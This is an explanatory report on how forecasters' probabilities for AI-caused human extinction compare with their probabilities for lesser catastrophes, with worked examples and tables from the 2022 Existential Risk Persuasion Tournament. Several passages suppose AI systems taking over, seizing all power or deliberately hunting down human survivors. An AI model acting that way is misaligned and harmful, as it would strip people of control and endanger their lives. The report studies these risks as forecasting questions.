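# Ratios between AI extinction and lesser catastrophe estimates given by the same forecaster

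## The endpoints people forecast, and why anyone would convert between them

Researchers, professional forecasters and employees of AI companies regularly estimate the chance that AI will cause a disaster for humanity. Many of them call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. Forecasters differ in which disaster they mean. Some mean the death of everyone, while others mean an event that kills a large part of humanity, or a future in which people survive but AI systems hold the power. Fewer forecasters have given separate probabilities for two or more of these outcomes. Dividing one of a forecaster's probabilities by another gives a ratio, such as the chance of extinction as a fraction of the chance of a lesser catastrophe. Readers might want to use that ratio to convert other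 people's estimates from one outcome to another.

A 10% forecast can refer to human extinction, to extinction or disempowerment, or to mass death. In September 2026 the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of machine learning, about the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He thought 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", and Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic had put the chance above 10% the day before, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). The same month the research group AI Impacts published a survey in which 1,489 people gave the probability of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*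 (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity in a five-year period before 2100, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid.

Journalists often treat such figures as competing estimates of the same outcome. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) listed Hinton's 10% alongside the 10–25% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given for "civilizational catastrophe", and described them as "different numbers on the same claim". But a civilizational catastrophe may leave billions of people alive, so Amodei's range does not imply that he is at least as worried about extinction as Hinton.

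### What the endpoints are

An endpoint is the outcome a forecaster assigns a probability to. The most severe is extinction, which ordinarily means that no humans are left. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying", in a report that Scripps News carried.

Forecasting tournaments have used a slightly looser definition. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000", according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute. With about 8.3 billion people alive, that means fewer than one person in 1.6 million would survive. One team of participants pointed out that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand, so a disaster that spared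 them and killed everybody else would not count. Other sources use "extinction" much more loosely. Alongside the tournament's extinction estimates, Hadshar lists one from the forecasting platform Metaculus for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 95%, which could leave some 400 million survivors.

The tournament's lesser endpoint was an event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, here called a 10% catastrophe. In its 2026 panel, the institute tightened the wording: of everyone living when a five-year period begins, more than a tenth must be dead when it ends. At today's population, that means more than 830 million deaths. Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades rather than within five years, so Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* expresses doubt that anything in recorded history would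 qualify.

"Catastrophe" is therefore nearly useless for comparison without a stated threshold. *Global catastrophe* can mean ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, a threshold that *Extinction of the human species* attributes to Bostrom and Ćirković, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at a tenth of the population. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, used a lower threshold than either, defining an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised one result as a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do damage on a scale "that could kill millions", although a purely financial loss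 could have met the study's definition.

In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power. People may or may not die as a result. Mass death could also happen without a takeover, for example if a group of people used AI to design a pathogen that killed a billion others while humans remained in charge. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives separate figures for the two outcomes. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for historical and other analogues to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Depending on how he combined them, his average estimate was roughly 16–26% for AGI taking control of the resources humans now hold, and 0.03–4% for human extinction by 2070. He drew these numbers from analogies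 and offered them as starting points, so they carry little weight as forecasts, but they show how much one author's estimate can depend on the choice of endpoint.

Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which a permanent collapse of civilization or permanent subjection to AI systems would also bring about. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the simpler proposal that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species, and rejects it. Everyday usage has not kept the two apart. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, for instance, uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of existential risk, for the risk of extinction from AI alone; he at least announces the choice at the start of Gowers (2026), *How worried should we be about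 extinction risk from AI?*

Some questions combine several outcomes into a single "bundled" endpoint. The best-known is from AI Impacts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes the 2023 survey's wording, which asked respondents for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who answers 10% may believe that extinction accounts for nine of those ten percentage points or only one, and nobody can recover the split from the answer.

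### Cause and date

An estimate also has a cause and a date. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting skill, found that many experts made predictions too vague to check. Harford, a columnist at the Financial Times, describes Tetlock's remedy as tying the forecast to an objective measure and setting a deadline.

Forecasts can cover catastrophes caused by AI or by anything at all. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a 10% catastrophe from any source by 2100, again assuming rapid AI progress, compared with the 10% for AI alone. The institute also divided each respondent's AI figure by their total, and the median share was about two-thirds. Both figures in that ratio concern the same endpoint and differ only in cause, so it measures how much of the danger people ascribe to AI, not how often a catastrophe would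 end in extinction.

The meaning of "caused by AI" varies between forecasts. Ord's estimate is for "unaligned artificial intelligence", meaning systems whose goals conflict with ours. The forecasters quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* considered any catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". A war that began with a faulty but obedient military system might count under the second definition but not under Ord's.

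Changing the date can change an estimate greatly, even when everything else stays the same. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity under rapid progress, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Under slow progress, the figure for 2100 fell to 2%. Yet dates are easily lost. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) first quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later renders it as "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Some questions have no calendar date. In the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, will_aldred (2024) counted from the arrival of AGI, whenever that may be.

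Four published figures of 10% look like this once all the parts are written out:

| Who gave 10% | Endpoint | Cause | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, in NDTV Profit | Death of all humans | AI | Within a decade |
| Median respondent to AI Impacts, in SMARTmania | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI | No year in the 2023 wording |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI | By 2100, given rapid progress by 2030 |
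| Ord, in Hadshar | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Unaligned AI | By 2120 |

A ratio between two endpoints is straightforward to interpret only when both forecasts use the same cause and date. Dividing Hinton's 10% by the expert panel's 10% gives 1, which would imply that every AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill the rest. Neither Hinton nor the panel has claimed this. The two figures come from different forecasters and cover different periods, one of ten years and the other of more than seventy.

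### Why one person's answers are better than two people's

Comparing different people would be a problem even if the dates matched. Suppose that A has given a figure for extinction and B a figure for a 10% catastrophe. Simple arithmetic splits their quotient into two parts:

A's extinction ÷ B's catastrophe = (A's extinction ÷ A's catastrophe) × (A's catastrophe ÷ B's catastrophe)

The first part is the quantity of interest. The second is only the disagreement between A and B about how dangerous AI is in general, and such disagreements are very large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study of 22 people, the group worried about AI put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Both groups were forecasting the same endpoint, cause and date, yet their answers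 differed by a factor of more than 160. Discussion does not reliably close such gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument in the 2022 tournament, neither specialists nor generalists had materially moved the other side.

Dividing one person's extinction estimate by another's catastrophe estimate can give an impossible result. In that tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) put the chance of a 10% catastrophe from AI by the same year at 2.13%. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.4, which would mean that 140% of such catastrophes end in extinction.

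When both figures come from one person, the second part of the product disappears. Somebody who doubts that very capable AI will exist by 2100 will give low probabilities for both endpoints, and dividing one by the other cancels much of the effect of that doubt. This report therefore uses the within-forecaster ratio, which is one person's probability for the graver endpoint divided by the same person's probability for the lesser one, for the same cause and date.

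The cancellation is incomplete, however, because some beliefs affect one estimate much more than the other. Several tournament teams argued that an AI system would have little reason to spend the resources needed to hunt down people in remote places. A forecaster who finds this persuasive will greatly lower the extinction estimate but may leave the catastrophe estimate unchanged, so the ratio still reflects that judgement, as it should.

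### From a ratio to a conversion factor

People have practical reasons to want every estimate to refer to the same endpoint. Risk analysts multiply the probability of an event by its severity, and *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* warns that published estimates of existential hazards refer to different severities, some of them vague. Gowers, for example, calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The calculation works because extinction kills everyone. Using the probability of a takeover, or of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, would give the wrong result, possibly by a factor of ten. Anyone who has only one of those probabilities will want a way to convert it into a probability of extinction.

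An invented example shows the proposed method. For AI by 2100, Anna gives a 4% probability of a 10% catastrophe and a 1% probability of extinction, so her within-forecaster ratio is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Ben has published only a catastrophe probability, 8%, for the same cause and date. Using Anna's ratio as a conversion factor, we multiply 8% by 0.25 to get 2%, which we might then report as Ben's implied probability of extinction.

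Ben may not agree with the converted figure, since his 8% is compatible with very different estimates of extinction. Perhaps most of it comes from pandemics that people start with help from AI. If he expects a majority of humanity to survive those, he might put extinction at 0.1%, and the converted figure would be twenty times too high. Or he may believe that any AI system able to kill a tenth of humanity could and would kill everyone. His own estimate of extinction would then be close to 8%, and the converted figure would be four times too low.

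The difficulty is easier to see when converting from extinction to a lesser catastrophe. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the probability of human extinction at about one half, according to SMARTmania. Dividing that by Anna's ratio of 0.25 to find his probability of a 10% catastrophe gives 200%. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, Irving's ratio must be at least about 0.5, twice Anna's.

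Multiplying probabilities from separate questions can be valid. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* takes a median forecast of 33% for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity and multiplies it by forecasters' probability that AI would be the cause if such a disaster happened. The second question was written to follow from the first, so the product estimates the probability that AI causes such a disaster. That estimate is imprecise, because the middle half of answers to the second question ran from 15% to 75%, which gives products from about 5% to 25%. Anna's ratio has no such connection to Ben's forecast. Borrowing it assumes that people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is will roughly agree about how likely it is to end in extinction. When, if ever, is that assumption good enough to justify multiplying Ben's forecast by Anna's ratio?

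## What the ratio of two probabilities can and cannot mean

Anna's ratio of 0.25 is her probability that humanity is extinct by 2100, given that AI has caused a 10% catastrophe by then. To see why, write C for the catastrophe, E for extinction, and P(E | C) for the probability of E given that C happens. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, gives the basic rule, which here becomes:

P(E | C) = P(E and C) ÷ P(C)

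Extinction and a 10% catastrophe are nested endpoints, meaning that whenever the graver one happens, the lesser one has happened too. If AI has killed everyone, it has also killed more than a tenth of everyone. "E and C" is then the same event as E alone, and the rule shortens to:

P(E | C) = P(E) ÷ P(C)

Anna's ratio is 1% ÷ 4%, or 25%. A ratio above 1 would be incoherent, because no event can be more probable than a wider event that includes it. Someone who gave 5% to extinction and 4% to a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people would be implying a probability of minus 1% for such catastrophes with survivors.

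The probability of extinction "given" a catastrophe includes cases where the catastrophe did not cause the extinction. Suppose an AI-designed pandemic kills a fifth of humanity in 2050 and an unrelated AI system kills everyone else in 2090. Scenarios like this raise Anna's ratio because both endpoints have occurred, although the first disaster did nothing to bring about the second. Scenarios in which a catastrophe in 2098 leads to the death of the last survivors in 2103 lower her ratio, because extinction comes after the deadline.

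When the two estimates cover different periods, their ratio mixes severity with timing. In its adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, major declines in population and very low well-being. The median was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Dividing their estimates for an existential catastrophe by 2100 (20% and 0.12%) by these medians gives 0.5 for the worried group and 0.004 for the sceptics. The sceptics' low ratio does not show that they expect humanity to survive almost any AI disaster, because it also depends on when they expect harm to occur. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that the two groups disagree strongly about when the danger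 will arise.

### Could extinction come too slowly to count as a catastrophe?

Because of the tournament's five-year limit, a population decline spread over decades could in principle end in extinction without counting as a 10% catastrophe. The catastrophe endpoint would therefore include only nearly all extinction scenarios.

Whether humanity could slowly go extinct without a 10% catastrophe depends on what the 10% is a percentage of. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a related tournament question about engineered pathogens, which counts deaths among "humans alive at the beginning of the period". On that reading, avoiding a 10% catastrophe means that at least 90% of people survive every five-year period. There are about sixteen such periods between the tournament and 2100, and 0.9^16 is 0.185, so even if only 90% survived each one, about 1.5 billion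 people would still be alive at the end. Falling below 5,000 at that pace would take almost 700 years. Extinction by 2100 would therefore require at least one five-year period in which more than 10% of people died.

The other reading sets the threshold at 10% of today's population, or 830 million deaths. If 8.3 billion deaths were spread evenly over sixteen periods, about 520 million people would die in each. That is below the threshold, so a steady decline could end in extinction without any period counting as a catastrophe.

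The word "cause" is another reason the two endpoints may not be strictly nested. The pathogen question is whether the pathogen will be "the cause of death". If AI systems gradually took over the world's farmland, a forecaster might blame AI for the extinction but hunger for the individual deaths. Few people are likely to have put much probability on such cases, so treating the endpoints as nested should do little harm.

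### Do people's answers obey the rule?

The identity holds for coherent probabilities, but people often give incoherent ones. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, showed 45 students brief displays of 20 coloured shapes. On separate trials they asked, for example, how many of the shapes were red, how many were red squares, and how many of the red shapes were squares. When the correct answer to the last question was one third, the students' direct answers averaged 0.35. Dividing each student's answer for red squares by their answer for red shapes gave an average of 0.70.

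The researchers also recruited 557 people online to judge pairs of future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. People who directly estimated the probability of the first event given the second put it at 0.45 on average. The ratio computed from the other answers averaged 0.91 and was above 1 for five of the twelve pairs.

This is weaker evidence about AI forecasts than it looks. In the experiment on future events, each person answered only one question about each pair, so the impossible ratios do not show that any individual was incoherent. Participants also thought the events were far more likely than most forecasters think an AI catastrophe is, and "human extinction" is a simpler description than "humans walk on Mars and NASA merges". Still, Anna might not say 25% if someone asked her directly how likely a catastrophe is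 to end in extinction.

Zhao and colleagues got much better ratios by splitting the denominator into two parts. They asked some people for the probability that both the merger and the Mars landing would happen, and others for the probability that the merger would happen without the landing. When they used the sum of these answers as the denominator, the average ratio for future events fell from 0.91 to 0.50, close to the direct answers. A survey about AI could likewise ask for the probability of extinction and, separately, of a 10% catastrophe with survivors, then divide the first by the sum of the two, which can never give a ratio above 1.

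### Endpoints that overlap

An AI takeover and mass death, for which Christiano gives separate figures, are not nested, since either can happen without the other. With A for takeover and B for mass death, the rule is:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(B and not A)

To calculate the probability of mass death from the probability of takeover, a forecaster also needs to estimate how often a takeover would involve mass death and how likely mass death is without a takeover.

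An invented forecaster, Clara, gives takeover a 20% probability, thinks half of takeovers would involve mass death, and gives 6% to mass death without a takeover. Her probability of mass death is 10% + 6% = 16%. Dividing 16% by 20% gives 0.8, but her probability of mass death given takeover is only 0.5. The remaining 0.3 is her 6% divided by her 20%, and it has nothing to do with what happens after a takeover. If she lowered takeover to 5% and kept the other two numbers, mass death would come to 8.5% and the ratio to 1.7. A ratio above 1 can be coherent when the two outcomes only partly overlap.

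If Clara had published only her 20% and 16%, nobody could work out the 0.5. The overlap between two events can't be larger than the smaller of their probabilities, or smaller than either zero or P(A) + P(B) − 1. Clara's overlap could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 16%, and her P(B | A) anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Higher probabilities can narrow this range. Someone who gives 70% to takeover and 60% to mass death must have an overlap of at least 30%, which puts P(B | A) between 0.43 and 0.86. But if the two probabilities add up to less than 100%, the lower bound is zero, and the published figures are consistent with a belief that no takeover would involve mass death.

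### From one forecaster to a group

Tournaments and surveys usually publish group medians rather than each person's pair of answers. Among the tournament's experts, the medians were 6% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 20% for a 10% catastrophe. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.3, but this ratio of medians need not resemble the ratio of any expert in the group.

Consider three forecasters:

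| Forecaster | 10% catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| Second | 10% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Third | 30% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Median | 10% | 0.9% | 0.8 |

The ratio of the medians is 0.9% ÷ 10% = 0.09, while the median of the three forecasters' own ratios is 0.8. Two of the forecasters think a catastrophe would very probably end in extinction, and the other thinks it almost certainly would not. None of them gave estimates with a ratio close to 0.09. That figure comes from dividing the first forecaster's extinction estimate by the second's catastrophe estimate, because those are the two medians.

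If a group has an odd number of members and they rank in the same order on both questions, the same person supplies both medians, so the ratio of medians is that person's own ratio. That ratio may still be untypical of the group. If the second forecaster's extinction estimate were changed to 1% and the third's to 27%, the order would be the same on both questions and the ratio of medians would be 0.1, but the other two forecasters would each have a ratio of 0.9.

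The ratio of means, by contrast, is a weighted average of the individual ratios. The three forecasters' mean probability is 3.07% for extinction and 13.67% for catastrophe, which gives a ratio of 0.22. Each person's ratio is weighted by their catastrophe probability, so the third forecaster counts thirty times as much as the first. The result is a sensible answer to a different question, which is what ratio a single forecaster would have if they held the group's average probabilities.

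Missing answers can also distort the ratio of medians. Hadshar lists 30 AI experts who forecast a 10% catastrophe from AI but only 29 who forecast extinction. One missing answer often makes little difference in a group of 30, but it can matter a lot in a smaller group. If the third of the three forecasters above had skipped the extinction question, the median for extinction would rise to 4.45% and the ratio of medians would rise from 0.09 to 0.45. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% for all 88 of them, but 0.225% for the 78 who also answered a survey afterwards. Dividing the smaller group's extinction median by the full group's catastrophe median would give a ratio two-fifths lower than using the full group for both. The remedy is to use only people who answered both questions and to report how many that leaves out.

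A forecaster who gives 2% to catastrophe and 0% to extinction has a ratio of 0, which a median can include. If someone gives 0% to both, the ratio is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek counts zero probabilities for things that could happen among the reasons to doubt that the ratio adequately explains conditional probability. Someone who gives 0% to an AI catastrophe can still have a view on whether anyone would survive one, and a survey could ask for it directly. Leaving such people out is defensible, but it biases the sample towards those who take the danger seriously. Replacing their zeros with small numbers is worse, because the ratio then depends entirely on which numbers the analyst picks.

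Many zeros come from rounding. A forecaster whose probabilities are 1.4% and 0.4% but who answers in whole percentages will write 1% and 0%, which changes the ratio from 0.29 to 0. If the second probability were 0.6%, both answers would be 1% and the ratio would be 1. At these low probabilities, a ratio computed from whole percentages carries almost no information.

### What a transfer assumes

Multiplying Ben's 8% by Anna's 0.25 gives 2%, which is Ben's probability of extinction only if he shares Anna's P(E | C). Without that assumption, nesting shows only that his probability of extinction is between 0% and 8%.

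Overlapping endpoints are harder, because applying one person's ratio to another's estimate can fail even when the two disagree only about the chance of takeover. Suppose David shares Clara's view that half of takeovers would involve mass death, and her 6% for mass death without a takeover, but gives takeover only 2%. His probability of mass death is 1% + 6% = 7%. Multiplying his 2% by Clara's plain ratio of 0.8 gives 1.6%, less than a quarter of that.

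A forecaster's ratio is always at least as large as the same forecaster's probability of extinction, because P(C) is at most 1. Dividing an extinction probability by a borrowed ratio smaller than that probability therefore gives a catastrophe probability above 100%, as with the 200% for Irving. Dividing by the third forecaster's ratio of 0.01 multiplies an extinction estimate by 100, so the result is impossible for anyone who puts extinction above 1%. For the second forecaster, who puts it at 8%, the result is 800%.

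A result like that at least makes the bad assumption obvious, but multiplication can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable. Multiplying the second forecaster's 10% for catastrophe by 0.01 gives an extinction probability of 0.1%, which is plausible but eighty times too low.

### Two models of severity

Whether people share a conditional probability depends partly on how they think the severity of AI disasters varies. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, takes the power law as his reference case. In a power law, the probability of at least x deaths falls as x rises:

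P(deaths ≥ x) = k × x^−a

The constant k reflects how frequent such disasters are, and the exponent a reflects how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. If we divide the probability that everyone dies by the probability that a tenth of humanity dies, k cancels. The ratio is 10^−a, because the first death toll is ten times the second.

Hanson collected exponents for deaths in several kinds of disaster. The exponent is 0.41 for wars, which gives a ratio of 0.39, and 1.4 for terrorist attacks, which gives a ratio of 0.04. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* finds that past disasters of many kinds killed 1% of the population about 0.02 times a year and 10% about 0.002 times a year. Disasters ten times as severe were therefore about ten times rarer, so the exponent is about 1. If that pattern continues up to extinction, the ratio is 0.1.

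Extrapolating the power law beyond the data is the weak step. No data include an event that killed most of humanity, and even within the data, a single exponent fits only part of the range. Disasters that kill 0.1% of people happen about 0.08 times a year, but the same law predicts 0.2.

A power law also doesn't account for the last survivors, so Hanson compares two cutoffs that could be added to it. With a hard cutoff, everybody is about equally vulnerable, so a disaster somewhat larger than one that kills most people kills everyone, and the ratio stays at 10^−a. With a soft cutoff, some people are much harder to kill because of where they live or what they have stored. He models this with 1/D = 1/S + 1/T, where D is the number who die, T is the population, and S is the severity, which follows the power law.

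Under the soft cutoff, killing a tenth of humanity takes a severity of T/9, and leaving fewer than 5,000 of 8.3 billion people alive takes about 1.7 million times T. The second disaster must be about 15 million times as severe as the first, compared with ten times under the hard cutoff. With the exponent for wars, this lowers the ratio from 0.39 to about 0.001. Hanson's own estimates for disasters like wars differ even more between the two cutoffs, because he counts only events that kill everyone. He puts the yearly chance at roughly one in a thousand with the hard cutoff and less than one in three million with the soft one.

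The soft cutoff seems closer to the truth for natural causes of death. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* estimates that a collapse would have to kill over 99.9% of people, leaving at most about eight million, before extinction became more likely than not. This reasoning would not apply to an AI system that searched for survivors, since remoteness and stored food protect people much less against an opponent that is looking for them.

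In the two-peaked model, either few people die or all of them do. Someone might believe this because they think humans will either stop a hostile AI system early or lose to it completely. If the lower peak lies entirely below a tenth of humanity, every disaster that kills more than a tenth kills everyone, and the ratio is 1. Real beliefs are unlikely to divide this neatly. Suppose there are 100 possible AI disasters, of which 10 kill everyone and 90 belong to the lower peak. If 5% of those 90 kill more than a tenth of humanity, 14.5 disasters count as catastrophes and the ratio is 10 ÷ 14.5, or 0.69. If the lower peak instead consists of pandemics that typically kill 15% of humanity, nearly all 100 disasters count and the ratio is close to 0.1, the same as in a power law with an exponent of 1.

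A single ratio can't show which model a forecaster has in mind, but also asking about a higher threshold could. The table gives each model's ratio with the lesser catastrophe defined as the death of 10% of humanity and as the death of 50%.

| Model | 10% to extinction | 50% to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 0.41 (wars) | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Power law, exponent 1 (past catastrophes) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
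| Power law, exponent 1.4 (terrorist attacks) | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Exponent 0.41 with a soft cutoff | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Two peaks, the lower one below 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Two peaks, the lower one around 15% | about 0.1 | about 1 |

A forecaster whose ratio rises from 0.1 to almost 1 as the threshold rises, as in the last row, considers both moderate and total disasters possible but gives little probability to anything in between. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, the ratio would rise only to 0.5.

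Most people who think about AI risk have more than one kind of disaster in mind and may model each differently. Suppose that pandemics started with help from AI have a ratio of 0.04 and attempted AI takeovers have a ratio of 0.9. A forecaster who thinks that three-quarters of 10% catastrophes would be pandemics and the rest takeovers has an overall ratio of 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.26. A forecaster who reverses the proportions has a ratio of about 0.69. The two agree about how deadly each kind of disaster would be, but using one's overall ratio for the other would give an error of a factor of 2.7.

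## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: paired answers on extinction and 10% mortality

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, more than a hundred people gave probabilities for both AI causing human extinction and AI killing 10% of humanity by the same dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's tables show the median answer to each question, so the ratios below are ratios of medians.

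### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or long-run risks in general. Hadshar swaps these two counts but also lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined groups of their own type, and later each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Participants could revise their forecasts during the tournament's four stages, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

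The tournament had 59 questions, many with several dates. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought this spread the discussion too thinly. The organisers asked him to concentrate on at least 15 questions, but he would rather have argued about a few central ones, such as when AI would become dangerous.

McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement gives existential risk a high priority, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' ratios therefore come from a self-selected group that may differ from AI researchers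 in general.

Nobody can reward a forecaster today for being right about 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and more accurate predictions of those answers earned higher scores. A forecaster with an unusual view could still score well by recognising that it was unusual. The scheme treated extinction and catastrophe as separate questions, so it did not directly reward a sensible ratio between them.

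Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, and most kept their forecasts, but the figures are too old to use as estimates of the danger today. They are useful here for comparing forecasts of extinction with forecasts of 10% mortality.

### The ratios for AI

These are the medians for AI as Hadshar reports them, with the ratio of extinction to catastrophe added for each date:

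| Group | Measure | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 10% catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters | Ratio | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| AI experts | 10% catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts | Ratio | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

For 2100, the experts and superforecasters differ much less on the ratio of extinction to catastrophe than on either probability. The experts' median is 7.9 times the superforecasters' for extinction and 5.6 times for catastrophe, while their ratio is 1.4 times as high. Because the probability of extinction is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by this ratio, most of the disagreement about extinction by 2100 comes from disagreement about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

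For 2050, the ratio of extinction to catastrophe explains far more of the gap between the groups. The experts' median for extinction is 37 times the superforecasters', because their median for catastrophe is 6.8 times as high and their ratio is 5.4 times as high. The groups therefore disagree almost as much about whether an AI catastrophe by 2050 would end in extinction as about whether one will happen.

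The superforecasters' ratio for 2030 is too fragile to rely on. Their medians are one in ten thousand for catastrophe and one in a million for extinction. Both are exact powers of ten, the sort of number people choose when they mean "extremely unlikely". If the extinction median had been one power of ten higher, at one in a hundred thousand, the ratio would have been 0.1 instead of 0.01. Karger says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". In the institute's own experiment with members of the public, the format of the question could change such answers enormously.

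### The ratios for other causes

The superforecasters also gave both probabilities for other causes, which shows whether there is anything unusual about AI:

| Cause | 10% catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio by 2030 | Ratio by 2050 | Ratio by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Non-anthropogenic (such as asteroids) | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
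| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | not asked | not asked | 0.013 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | not asked | not asked | 0.002 |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

AI has the highest ratio for 2100, almost ten times that of nuclear war. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. In their forecasts, AI is the leading source of extinction risk because its catastrophes are deadlier. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because AI may be able to hunt down survivors deliberately, which nuclear weapons and diseases can't do.

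The ratio for nuclear war, 0.019, lies between the two ratios given by the power law for wars, which are 0.39 with a hard cutoff and 0.001 with a soft one. The superforecasters' medians therefore imply that some people could survive in bunkers and on islands, but that these survivors would not be nearly impossible to kill.

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. The institute left engineered pathogens out of the main event because its funders worried that discussing them openly might spread dangerous ideas. Participants answered the survey once, without the months of debate that preceded the AI forecasts, so the comparison between the pathogen and AI figures is less exact.

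For all causes together, the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk depends on how one calculates the total. The institute asked about total risk as a separate question instead of adding up the individual risks. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave medians of 9.05% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, a ratio of 0.11. That is almost double the ratio of 0.06 from adding up their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and non-anthropogenic causes, which gives 7.98% for catastrophe and 0.47% for extinction. Medians do not have to add up, and some forecasters may have had other dangers in mind when they estimated the total.

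The experts' ratio for all causes by 2100 is 0.3, nearly three times the superforecasters' 0.11. The gap for AI over the same period is narrower.

### Why the forecasters put extinction so far below catastrophe

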